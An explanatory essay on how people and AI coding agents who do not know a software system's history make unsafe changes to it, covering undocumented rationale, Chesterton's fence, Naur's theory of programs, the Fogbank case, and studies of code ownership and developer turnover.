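# Unsafe software changes by contributors who do not know a system's history

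## How people and AI agents came to change systems they do not know

Many people usually build a large software system over many years, and the person changing it today is often not one of them. A newcomer can work out what the system does by reading the code, but it is much harder to learn from the code why a check exists, what an earlier team tried and abandoned, or which other system now relies on an odd behaviour. Engineers who have worked on the system for years know some of this, but a newcomer does not and may remove something that was preventing a failure.

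That risk has existed for as long as people have shared code, though its size in practice has to be measured. AI tools have changed its reach. An engineer with an AI assistant can make a working change to unfamiliar software within hours of first seeing it, and an AI agent can do the same with hardly any human involvement. Both may have shallow context, which means knowing what a system's code does now but not why it was written that way or what depends on it. Both may also be transient contributors, people or agents who work on a system briefly and are no longer involved when the consequences of their changes appear. The two conditions often occur together, but a contractor who spends a month reading old design documents before changing anything is transient without having shallow context, and an employee of ten years can have very shallow context in a colleague's part of the code.

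### How a change enters a system

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which stores the current code (the codebase) and its history. The history is a series of commits. Each commit records one change to the code, along with the author, the date and a message in which the author can explain the change in as much or as little detail as they choose.

A contributor normally proposes a change by opening a pull request, which colleagues can inspect and comment on before anyone merges the change into the shared code. Automated tests usually run at this stage too. A test is a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected, so it catches only what somebody thought to check. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) described an example from his work at the AI company Anthropic. He had Claude,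 the company's AI model, write a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. For a while, Claude tested the program at only one setting of its parameters, so it could easily have missed a bug that appeared only at other settings.

Suppose an online shop's payment code waits two seconds before it retries a failed charge. The wait looks like sloppiness to a newcomer because it slows the checkout and no comment explains it. But years ago an engineer found that the bank's computers treat two requests within a second of each other as two purchases. The shop's tests use a simulated bank without this quirk, so they all still pass if the newcomer deletes the wait. The reviewer, who joined last year, sees a faster checkout. The need for the wait is an unrecorded constraint, meaning a condition that a change must respect but that appears in no test, comment or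 document the contributor can find.

### What a coding agent has to go on

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs software through tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI describes the core of Codex as a loop connecting the user, the model and the tools the model calls. The model outputs a request to open a file or run the tests, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step.

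An agent does all of this within a context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the main items in the window before the user types anything are a context file (a document such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, kept with the code to instruct coding agents), notes saved automatically from earlier work, and the names of the available tools. The rest is added as the agent opens files and runs commands. When a long session fills the window, the program replaces the conversation with a summary and rereads up to five of the files the agent had been using. If the summary omits a detail from early in the session, the agent no longer has it unless it looks it up again.

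Anthropic's engineers wrote, in a post that VentureBeat quoted, that each new AI agent session "begins with no memory of what came before", so only saved notes carry over. Mishra-Sharma therefore had Claude keep a progress file. He recommended recording failed approaches in it, along with the reasons they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. A human team that never writes down its failed experiments has the same problem after a few members resign.

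*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. Lopopolo writes that whatever an agent cannot access in its context while it runs "effectively doesn't exist". If the team had settled a design question in a chat thread, the decision was as unknown to the agent as it would have been to a new hire who joined three months later. So the engineers moved plans, design documents and decision logs into the repository. The team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, and the code grew to about a million lines. Humans could review the changes but did not have to.

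That team began with an empty repository in August 2025, so the system had only five months of history, and its owners had arranged that history for agents to read. Lopopolo warned against assuming that the results carry over to places without a similar investment, and conditions in a twenty-year-old billing system are very different from his. An agent working there can search years of commits in minutes, which gives it an advantage over human newcomers, who rarely search that much history. This helps only if the agent runs the search and someone recorded why the code is the way it is.

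### From weeks to hours

According to Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report*, published in January 2026, the time engineers need to get started on an unfamiliar codebase "began to collapse from weeks to hours" in 2025. Anthropic also predicts "surge" staffing, in which companies move engineers at short notice onto tasks that require deep knowledge of a codebase, without the usual dip in productivity while they learn. The company describes its forecasts as a reading of what it sees among customers, not as certainties. If this one comes true, many ordinary employees will become transient contributors.

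Anthropic sells the models behind such tools, and it offers only thin evidence for the claim, a single customer story. The chief technology officer at a customer of Augment Code, a startup whose programming tools use Claude, estimated that a project would take four to eight months, and it took two weeks. An executive's estimate is a weak basis for comparison. The story also gives the length of the project, not the time its engineers needed to get started, and Anthropic does not mention whether they were new to the code or how their work held up afterwards. A longer version, Anthropic's *Augment unlocks complex codebases with Claude on Google Cloud*, puts the time to get started at one to two days. Google Cloud's *Augment Code* gives the same figure and describes the product as a chat assistant running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Today's agents are far more capable, so this one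 anecdote may well understate how quickly someone new to a system can now start work.

DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, has published figures based on more people. It counts the days from a new hire's first day to their tenth merged pull request. *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise*, which DX published in September 2025, reported 49 days for people who used AI daily and 91 for those who did not use it, across six multinational companies. Using a sample of 400 companies, Reock (2026) reported in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* that daily users averaged 33 days, down from 39 a quarter earlier.

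People who use AI tools daily may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. The result agrees with Anthropic's claim in direction but not in size. That comparison is loose, because an engineer can make a first useful change long before a tenth, and new hires do much besides coding in their first month. Reock himself pointed out that the count does not show how deeply new hires understand the systems they work on, which would be the most useful thing to know for safety.

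Anthropic's trends report also includes the finding that engineers tend to give AI tasks that are well defined or easy to verify, and to keep for themselves high-level design and anything that needs organizational context or "taste". This is hard to reconcile with surge staffing. The finding comes from a study of the company's own staff. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One interviewee blamed a "cold start problem", because Claude would by default lack much of what the engineer knew about how the team's code worked. The engineer found it easier to do the job than to write all of that into a prompt.

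METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar in an earlier study of experienced developers working on code they knew well. The developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, and one factor METR identified was how much unstated knowledge the work required. The speeds measured in that study are now out of date. METR (2026) thinks developers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026, but could not measure this reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to join a study that made them work without it.

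Other people at Anthropic gave Claude tasks for which they had little context, as long as the tasks also seemed simple. One of them now worked on databases and other code that they would once have been "scared to touch". The weakness of this policy is that the people judging whether a task is simple do not know the code, so they could mistake a risky change, such as deleting a two-second wait, for a simple one.

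The interviews also suggest that some of the old ways of learning a system's history were becoming less common. One employee took 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude, including many they would once have asked colleagues. Another observed that people learn how a system works by tracking down a hard bug by hand, and that they learn less when Claude finds the fault directly. The interviewees worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and answered under their own names. They were speaking in August 2025 about models that are now old, and said that what they would delegate kept changing. It has probably changed considerably since then. Anthropic has reported that the number of changes its staff merge per day grew more than tenfold.

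### Knowledge that stays out of the code

"Organizational context" covers several things that have more exact names. One is tacit knowledge, which a person has gained by experience and has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958). For example, an engineer on the payment team might glance at a graph of failed charges and sense that the bank's systems are about to fail, well before any alarm, but be unable to explain what in the graph suggested it.

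Tribal knowledge is what a team remembers and passes on in conversation but has not written down. Everyone on the payment team may know about the bank's double charges, and may tell new hires about them as a funny story. Any of them could explain the problem in a code comment in a minute, but nobody has, so the knowledge lasts only as long as enough of them stay. AI tools do not seem to have replaced these conversations, even at Anthropic. An employee there told The Peterman Post that a new hire can learn the technical side mostly from Claude but still needs a human "onboarding buddy" to learn how the team works together and how to win support for a project.

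Design rationale means the reasons for a design decision, including the options the designers rejected. For the two-second wait, it might include that the team first tried labelling each charge with a unique number so that the bank could recognise a repeat, but the bank's computers ignored the label. A clever newcomer who learns about the double charges but not about this failed attempt will propose the labels again.

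One piece of knowledge can fit more than one of these descriptions. Rationale is defined by its content, and it may be found in a document, in a team's conversation or in one person's instincts. Knowledge is tribal because of who holds it and how they pass it on, and tacit because its holder has never found words for it. The distinction matters in practice because better documents would preserve the story about the bank but do much less for the feeling about the graph, which a newcomer might acquire only by working for months beside the engineer who has it.

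### Chesterton's fence

Programmers have a proverb for the newcomer's position, *Chesterton's fence*. It comes from an essay in *The Thing* (1929) in which the English writer G. K. Chesterton defended the family household against reformers. He imagined a reformer who sees no use in a fence across a road and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer answers that this is exactly why the first must not touch it, but that he may be allowed to destroy it once he can explain what the fence is for.

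Chesterton argued that whoever built a fence presumably expected some good to come of it. A reformer who wants to remove the fence can't judge whether the builder's reason was good enough until he knows what it was. If the fence looks completely senseless to him, he has probably missed something.

Chesterton's rule forbids a reformer to remove a fence while he is ignorant of its purpose, but permits it once he knows. He may find that the purpose was bad from the start, that it has become bad, or that the fence no longer serves it. Chesterton's own example was Joan of Arc, who knew why women wore skirts and for that reason had the best claim to go without one. Similarly, a newcomer who learned what the two-second wait was for, and that the bank had since replaced its computers, would be justified in deleting it. It is less clear whether programmers can practically follow the rule in code full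 of behavior that nobody intended.

Contributors who change software often never talk to anyone who knows why it was written that way. The trouble starts when a reason isn't written down. An engineer who adds a wait to a shop's payment code, for example, may think its purpose is obvious. A later contributor doesn't find the reason, either because they don't look or because there is nothing to find. Their change then passes the available checks, since test writers and reviewers can check only for what they know about. The failure appears later, perhaps on the first evening when the connection to the bank falters and the shop charges several hundred customers twice.

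A one-line comment, a question to an older colleague, or a simulated bank with the real bank's quirk would have prevented the double charge. AI can make a recorded reason much easier to find, but it cannot recover one that nobody recorded or remembers. It also increases the amount of code to check. Lopopolo's team left most review to agents and put few obstacles in the way of merging, reasoning that with so much code arriving, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may well be right for an internal product with some hundreds of users, where mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. But the double charge might take months to appear, and by then the engineer who deleted the wait could be on another project, or the agent's session could be long over.

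## What a system's code does not say

A program runs just as well after everyone has forgotten why it was written the way it was. People can therefore forget the reason for the two-second wait in the payment code, and much else that someone changing the program would want to know, without any visible effect. The table sorts this knowledge into seven kinds, with examples from the same imaginary shop.

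| Kind of knowledge | Example | Where it usually is | How a newcomer can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a choice | Why the code waits two seconds before retrying | The author's memory, sometimes a commit message or design document | From records if someone wrote it down, otherwise by asking; the code allows only a guess |
| Options tried and rejected | The bank ignored the unique labels the team put on charges | Memories, chat threads, abandoned pull requests | Mostly by asking |
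| Dependencies outside the repository | The finance team's program reads the payment log and needs its odd date format | Contracts, regulations, other teams' code | From records kept elsewhere, or by asking the other team |
| Past incidents behind a safeguard | A limit on refunds dates from the night a bug refunded one order 900 times | Postmortems (written accounts of incidents), old bug reports, memories | From records, if the newcomer suspects there was an incident |
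| Operating knowledge | Failed charges double every Monday morning; nobody should restart the refund job halfway | Monitoring data and operators' experience | Normal levels from monitoring, weak points by asking; some of it perhaps never |
| Status | Customers use the folder named "checkout-old"; "checkout-new" is an abandoned experiment | Deployment settings, traffic logs, the team's memory | Mostly from the running system |
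| Who knows | The engineer who dealt with the bank has moved to another department | The team's memory, and roughly the commit history | By asking around |

The last column gives the usual case, but any of these facts could have been written in a comment beside the code, where a newcomer would read it. Once the last person who remembers an unwritten fact has left, nobody can learn it by asking.

Rejected options leave especially little trace in the code, because it contains only the chosen option. A program has to name the things it calls, so a reader can list them, but it does not have to name the programs that rely on it. The finance team's program could be in a repository the newcomer has never heard of, and searching the shop's own code for the date format would not reveal that the program depends on it. A legal duty to keep payment records for seven years might appear in the code only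 as the number 7.

A safeguard is code or a procedure that exists to prevent a particular failure, and a working one gives little evidence that it is useful. If a limit on refunds has not stopped anything in three years, the bug it guards against may be gone or only rare. Logs can also mislead about whether code is still in use, because a job that runs once a year at tax time looks unused for the other eleven months. Programmers often search the commit history for someone who knows the code, but *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (Ko, DeLine and Venolia, 2007) cites earlier research that found this unreliable. The last person to change a file may only have renamed something in it.

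### The questions developers could not answer

Two studies at Microsoft, both from before the current AI tools, give some idea of which gaps trouble programmers most. In one, Ko and her colleagues sat beside 17 developers during ordinary work and noted what each was trying to find out, where they looked and whether they succeeded.

The figures come from *The Next IDE*, a set of slides by Venolia (2010), one of the three researchers. Developers searched 18 times for the reason why code worked the way it did. They found an answer five times and postponed or abandoned the search eight times, and the other five searches were unfinished when the observation ended. The failure rate of 44 percent was second only to that of searches for the cause of a program's current state, at 61 percent.

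Eighteen searches is a small sample, and most of the teams were fixing bugs at the time, which affects what people ask. But Ko and colleagues' explanation is still convincing. In most cases the design knowledge existed only in coworkers' minds. Some was in bug reports, emails and personal notebooks, but developers rarely searched these because they expected them to be out of date. One developer complained that after long design meetings "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

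Developers had much more success with questions about the implications of a change. They asked such questions 14 times and always got an answer, but 13 of the answers came from a coworker. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right. A contributor without coworkers to ask would have had to find nearly all of these answers some other way.

*Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (LaToza and Myers, 2010) surveyed 179 Microsoft developers about the hard questions they had recently faced about code, and sorted their replies into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. Rationale was the largest category, with 42 reports, compared with 26 for debugging. Fifteen people wanted to know why code had not been written another way, 14 why it had been written the way it was, and nine whether it was intentional, accidental or a hack. A few reported questions that fall under other rows of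 the table, such as what depends on a design decision (four), whether code is dead (four) and who its owner or expert is (three). These counts reflect what people remembered and found striking, so they do not measure how often each question comes up.

Many mistakes have nothing to do with lost history. For *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, LaToza and Myers studied 13 developers in a laboratory and found that half of the bugs the developers introduced were linked to questions about which statements a program can reach along its possible paths. The code contains the answers to these questions, but finding them by hand is slow. A coding agent ought to be good at this kind of search.

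### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the missing knowledge was the main thing programmers produce, and in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) he called it the program's theory. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has a program's theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the real world and why it is as it is, and can see how to fit a new demand into the existing design.

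Naur drew on two cases that he knew firsthand or from people involved. In one, a group wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. The newcomers had the annotated code, full documentation and the original group's advice. Yet in several of their main proposals, they overlooked facilities described at length in the documentation and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

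The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the longtime programmers solved easily.

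Naur argued that a programmer who modifies a program must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought no list of criteria could capture such a resemblance, just as none can capture what makes two faces or tunes alike. Similarly, a student who can recite Newton's laws but does not see that they apply to a pendulum lacks Newton's theory. Naur concluded that nobody can write a program's theory down, and that newcomers acquire it by working closely with people who have it. He considered a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the code still runs. He called reviving the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and recommended that a new team usually discard the code and start again.

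The compiler case supports a weaker conclusion. The original group put its objections into words, and the newcomers understood them and built a working compiler. But the group had apparently been unable to predict, while writing the documentation, where a reader would go wrong. Having someone who could answer questions helped the newcomers, while more documents might not have.

The argument about resemblance also has a gap. People learn to recognise faces by seeing many of them, without a list of criteria. A reader who studies enough code, tests and past changes might develop a similar sense of how a program's parts belong together. Naur came close to allowing this when he wrote that revival is costly at best and may produce a theory different from the original. A different theory will often be good enough, but it can be coherent and still wrong about one odd detail, such as the two-second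 wait.

Naur's argument is strongest for the kind of judgement the compiler's designers had. It does not show that plain facts, such as the bank's double charges, are hard to write down.

### Fogbank and what the makers never knew

The makers of a thing sometimes do not fully know why it works, although Naur assumed that a program's original team had its theory. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed to make Fogbank again.

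According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old production facilities. The agency built a new plant, but in March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems cost $69 million.

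"Fogbank: Lost KnowledgeRegained", a 2009 journal article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that the original raw material contained an impurity that the finished product needed. The original makers did not know this, and the new plant's more effective purification removed the impurity. Even a complete record of what the makers knew would have left out the impurity's role.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or the knowledge, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff made the work harder. But the Los Alamos article described the agency as having lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of the material, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Los Alamos is one of the agency's own design laboratories, which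 gives its version some weight. Both accounts could be partly right if the agency still had a recipe that was not enough on its own.

Lost knowledge was only one reason for the $69 million cost. GAO mostly blamed management, because the new plant opened about a year late and the agency made too little use of the pilot plant. The agency had also considered a substitute material in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Computer models were also too crude to show that the substitute would behave identically, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved, and the agency took up the substitute again. A record of why a team rejected an option is useful because a later team can check whether the reasons still hold.

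Like the impurity, an accidental feature of software can matter without anyone knowing it. Suppose a slow database search in the shop's code happens to delay every repeated charge by more than a second. Nobody planned the delay or knows that it prevents double charges. A newcomer who speeds up the search will find no warning in the history, and the veterans won't know to warn them. Only a test against the bank's real behaviour, or a failure, would reveal the connection.

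### Unwritten rules that agents found in the code

Some knowledge that engineers call undocumented is in the code, but scattered over many files. In April 2026 Meta described more than 50 "non-obvious patterns" in one of its data-processing systems, which has over 4,100 files. Two modes of the system use different field names for the same operation, and an engineer who swaps them gets wrong output without an error message. One stage gives a field a temporary name that a later stage changes, so code that refers to the wrong name fails silently. Dozens of entries in lists of permitted values are labelled "deprecated", which normally means that they will be removed, but engineers must never delete them because the system needs them to stay compatible with stored or transmitted data.

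Meta's AI agents compiled the list by reading the files, and the richest findings came from asking what tribal knowledge was "buried in code comments". At least some of the list must therefore have been in writing already, where few people would come across it, although Meta writes that nobody had written any of it down before. An agent could hardly have found the shop's double charges this way, since no file mentions them.

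Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied similar knowledge by giving a coding agent tasks from specialised software projects. The agent solved 19.1 percent of them. Supplying the source code of everything a correct solution relied on raised that rate by only about a fifth.

In one failed task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a question-answering engine, which finds relevant passages and hands them to a language model. Its code ran without error and failed every test, because it broke two unwritten rules:

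- The project wraps each user's question in a fixed template before converting it into numbers for comparison with the stored passages. The passages need the same template for the comparison to work well, and the agent left it out.
- Other parts of the project look up their language model in a shared registry. The agent never registered the model, so those parts silently used a default one.

Jiang and colleagues used this and other failures to derive three properties of what they call tacit knowledge. It is latent, meaning that it emerges during development work and is hard to learn by reading. It is also dispersed across pieces of code that depend on one another. Finally, an agent without this knowledge does not notice that it is missing.

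To remedy this, they had the agent practise rewriting existing functions whose bodies they had removed, and compared the results with the originals. A program then turned the differences into short lessons and showed them to the agent whenever it opened related code. The success rate rose to 32.1 percent.

This knowledge was only partly tacit. Nothing in the project stated the two rules, but one part of the code wrapped the questions in the template and other parts consulted the registry. A reader who compared those files could have worked out both rules. Jiang and colleagues conclude that direct analysis of source code cannot recover such knowledge, but their results are less clear-cut. When they drew the lessons straight from the source code, without the practice, the agent still solved 27.5 percent of the tasks, achieving about two-thirds of the full improvement.

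Two engineers also classified a sample of 75 lessons. Nearly all were business rules, ways of using or connecting pieces of code, or conventions for handling errors. The classification has no category for rejected options, past incidents or people to ask. Practice on the code taught the agent useful things about how the project works, but much of the table at the start of this section concerns other kinds of knowledge.

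### What a more capable agent could infer

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that a more capable agent infers more from code but "cannot infer a decision that left no trace". He adds that it cannot determine whether a decision it does infer has since been reversed. He does not test these claims.

The experiments by Jiang and colleagues give the first half of the claim only mixed support. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, solved 16.0 percent of the tasks on its own, fewer than two other models did. With the lessons it solved 42.8 percent, the best result in the study. On these tasks, general ability helped an agent use knowledge about a project more than it helped the agent find that knowledge unprompted. Newer models may well do better, since the evidence for rules like the template and the registry is available.

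The second half is true almost by definition, so the practical questions are how many decisions leave no trace and how much an agent can establish from one. The two-second wait is a trace. A capable agent, knowing a good deal about payment systems, would probably list double charges among the possible reasons for it. It might also list a limit on how often the bank accepts requests, or code left over from debugging. The line of code would look the same in each case, so a better agent can guess better but cannot confirm a guess from the code alone. Often a guess is enough, because an agent that thinks double charges are possible has good reason to leave the wait alone or ask someone.

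Being more capable helps an agent much less when nothing in the code hints at the right guess. An agent could not learn from the shop's repository that the finance team's program depends on the date format, although it could find out if it had access to that team's code. Reversed decisions are hard because the code can stay the same after the reason for it is gone. If the bank has replaced its computers, the shop's code still contains the wait, and an agent that correctly works out why the wait was added may keep it for years after it stopped being needed.

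## What studies of newcomers, ownership and turnover found

The double charges at the online shop are a made-up example. Researchers have mostly compared commit histories with bug records to find out whether real systems fail more often when people who barely know them make changes. Neither source shows what anyone knew at the time, so researchers use the amount of work a person has done on a piece of code as a rough measure of how well that person knows it.

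### Measuring who owns a component

In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues introduced the measures that many later studies borrowed. They studied Windows Vista and Windows 7, treating each compiled file, such as a program or a shared library, as one component. For each component, they calculated each person's share of the commits since the previous release. People with less than 5 percent are minor contributors, and the rest are major contributors. The component's ownership is the largest share any one person holds.

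Suppose seven people made 100 commits to the shop's payment component since its last release. Amira made 62, Ben 20, Carla 10, and four others two each. The component's ownership is 62 percent, and it has three major and four minor contributors. The newcomer who deletes the two-second wait is one of the minor contributors. The engineer who originally dealt with the bank could be another, if she wrote most of the code years ago and has only tidied it twice since the last release. Both would be counted the same way, although the engineer knows why the wait is there.

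In both versions of Windows, Bird and colleagues found that the number of low-expertise developers and the top owner's share were related to faults before release and failures afterwards. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014) summarised these results in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* before trying to repeat them. In their summary, the ownership measures correlated strongly with faults before release, and more strongly than a component's size or complexity did. The number of minor contributors had the strongest correlation. Changing the threshold for a minor contributor from 5 percent to anywhere between 2 and 10 percent made little difference.

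Bird and colleagues also tested a method that predicts faulty components from records of who contributed to them. Its predictions became much worse when they removed low-expertise contributions from the data, so those contributions help predict which components are faulty. Later researchers have sometimes described the result as showing that Windows would have had fewer faults without those contributions, but that does not follow.

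### Attempts to repeat the result

Three later studies tested the same idea on other software. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc used seven open-source Java projects. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, then studied seven other projects in six programming languages. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, returned to Microsoft and studied Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Because a single file has few contributors, they counted anyone who made less than half of its commits as a minor contributor.

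The table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely a ranking of the system's parts by number of minor contributors matches a ranking by number of bugs. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Study | Software | Parts compared | Correlation of minor contributors with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foucault and colleagues, 2014 | Seven Java projects | Packages (groups of related files) | 0.27 to 0.77 |
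| Foucault and colleagues, 2014 | Seven Java projects | Single files | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2015 | Seven other open-source projects | Modules that the researchers marked out by hand | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| Greiler and colleagues, 2015 | Four Microsoft products | Directories | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Greiler and colleagues, 2015 | Four Microsoft products | Single files | 0.26 to 0.50 |

The 2014 study by Foucault and colleagues found a weaker link between minor contributors and bugs than the one at Microsoft, though it has a reputation as a failed replication. It counted a correlation as significant only if it exceeded 0.5, and fewer than half of the projects met that threshold even in the most favourable setting. For packages, however, the correlation was positive in all seven projects. A more serious problem is that a package's size usually predicted its bugs better than minor contributors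 did. When the researchers held package size constant, the correlations with minor contributors fell to between 0.13 and 0.47, and in four of the seven projects they were too weak to distinguish from chance.

For the 2015 follow-up, Foucault and colleagues identified bug fixes by reading the commits, because automatic methods miss many and mislabel others. The link between minor contributors and bugs was stronger this time, but the number of minor contributors also correlated with the total number of developers, at 0.90 to nearly 1. In these projects, between half and four-fifths of the developers were minor contributors everywhere they worked, so a module with many developers inevitably had many minor contributors. The data could not show whether bugs were associated with unfamiliar developers or just with more developers.

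The researchers also counted two groups separately: minor contributors who did major work on another module, and people who were minor contributors everywhere. Neither count was more closely related to bugs than the original measures. If being new to the whole project were the main danger, the second count might have predicted bugs better.

At Microsoft, Greiler and colleagues found that files in which no single person had made at least half of the commits had, on average, six times as many bugs as other files. They also trained a program to pick out buggy files from ownership data alone. About three-quarters of the files it picked had a bug, but it missed more than 60 percent of the buggy files. The researchers did not adjust the file results for file length, which is a weakness, since size mattered so much in the Java projects.

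Their interviews with engineers may be more informative than the correlations. The Office team discouraged strong ownership. Its engineers worked on many different files, and an expert in the area had to know about and approve each change. The engineers worried about files that, to their surprise, many people had been changing, but not about files that a group shared on purpose. Only nine engineers took part in these discussions, but the distinction makes sense, because a minor contributor is much less dangerous if someone who knows the code sees the change.

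The development process may also explain why the results vary. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a relationship between ownership and faults in Windows Vista, the Eclipse programming environment and the Firefox browser, but the relationship was stronger in some projects than in others. In many open-source projects, a few people do most of the work and many others fix one bug and leave. Foucault and colleagues suspected that the quality of such a project depends mainly on those few.

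### Why difficult code attracts many people

The shop's payment component has to change whenever a tax rule changes or a bank or card company changes its requirements, so engineers from many teams edit it. It also has many bugs because it is difficult. It would have both many minor contributors and many bugs even if every minor contributor did flawless work.

Bugs could also increase the number of contributors, because people from other teams may step in to repair a component that keeps failing. Greiler and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding bug-fixing commits from their ownership counts, which made little difference to the results. But in interviews they found other reasons why a file had no clear owner. One team might be handing it over to another, or the system's design might be so tangled that several teams had to edit the same file. Either could cause bugs regardless of who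 edited the file.

Holding size constant removes some of this confusion, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A short piece of code that connects to a bank can be much harder to change safely than a long one that prints receipts. The same doubt applies to a Linux study that Greiler and colleagues cite, in which Meneely and Williams found that files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw. A file that so many developers need to change is probably central to something complicated.

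Foucault and colleagues note that Rahman and Devanbu examined individual lines of code and found that those implicated in bugs were strongly associated with a single developer's contribution. This fits badly with the idea that code gets worse when more people work on it. Code that only one person has worked on may have had too few readers.

A team deciding where to test and review most carefully can use the number of minor contributors as a warning sign, as Greiler and colleagues recommend, without knowing why it is associated with bugs. But a manager who wants to know whether keeping newcomers out of the payment component would reduce its bugs needs better evidence. The cleanest test would randomly assign similar changes to people who know a system and people who do not, then count the failures, but none of these studies did that.

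### Newcomers and leavers

Ownership is an imprecise measure of unfamiliarity, because a veteran may have made only a small share of the commits. Other researchers directly studied people joining and leaving. There was already some reason to think the organisation around the code mattered. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) had found that measures of Microsoft's organisational structure identified failure-prone parts of Windows Vista better than measures of the code's complexity or how much it had changed.

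The best-known turnover study, published by Audris Mockus in 2010, looked for factors associated with a higher chance of customer-reported defects in a large project at the telecommunications company Avaya. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reported that recent departures from an organisation were associated with more of these defects, but an influx of newcomers was not, "perhaps because newcomers get simple tasks at the start". Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20 percent of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though the code's technical complexity mattered more.

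*Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser. As in earlier work, more changes, more co-owners and less expertise were each associated with more defects. But after adjusting for the number of co-owners, the researchers found fewer defects in parts of the browser with more people joining, and also in parts with more people leaving. They called the result unexpected. It doesn't fit the pattern above, which, if it held generally, would mean that the danger comes from losing people who know the system and not from gaining people who don't.

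One possible reason is that Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome's team was growing rapidly. An engineer who leaves a growing team probably leaves behind colleagues who know the code, and perhaps has time to hand the work over. A wave of layoffs can, within a month, remove everyone who knew a component. The adjustment may also have affected the result, because the number of people joining and leaving rose and fell closely with the number of co-owners. When two measures are that closely correlated, the effect of one can easily be misattributed to the other in a statistical model.

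In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015) compared the six months before a release with the preceding six months in five open-source projects. They defined an external newcomer as someone who worked on the project in the later period but not in the earlier one. For each module, they measured how many lines these newcomers added or deleted and how many bug fixes the module later needed relative to its size.

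In three of the five projects, modules where newcomers had been more active needed more fixes. The other two showed the same tendency, but the data were too uncertain to rule out chance. The activity of people who had left showed no clear relationship with the number of fixes in any project. Foucault and colleagues concluded that newcomers' activity had a negative effect on quality. These results are the reverse of the pattern at Avaya.

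That conclusion looks too strong given their own figures. In four of the five projects, the activity of developers who stayed through both periods was also associated with more bug fixes. Busy modules may have more bugs, whoever works on them. The researchers could not separate newcomers' activity from factors such as module size in their statistical models. They also warned against concluding that newcomers introduced more bugs, because they knew of no reliable way to identify who had introduced a bug.

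The study is more useful for describing software that transient contributors work on all the time. At least 80 percent of the developers in these projects were newcomers or leavers, and only between 8 and 19 percent of newcomers stayed for another period. Yet the researchers had chosen the projects for their popularity and success. They found that in every module external newcomers changed, people with a longer history in the project were making changes too.

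Some of the newcomers also had relevant knowledge. In Ansible, a tool for managing servers, newcomers were most active in the module that connects it to cloud services. Two of the busiest worked for Rackspace, a cloud company, and wrote the part that connects Ansible to Rackspace's storage. They were new to Ansible's code but may well have known more about Rackspace's service than any long-time contributor to the project.

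### The protection of simple first tasks

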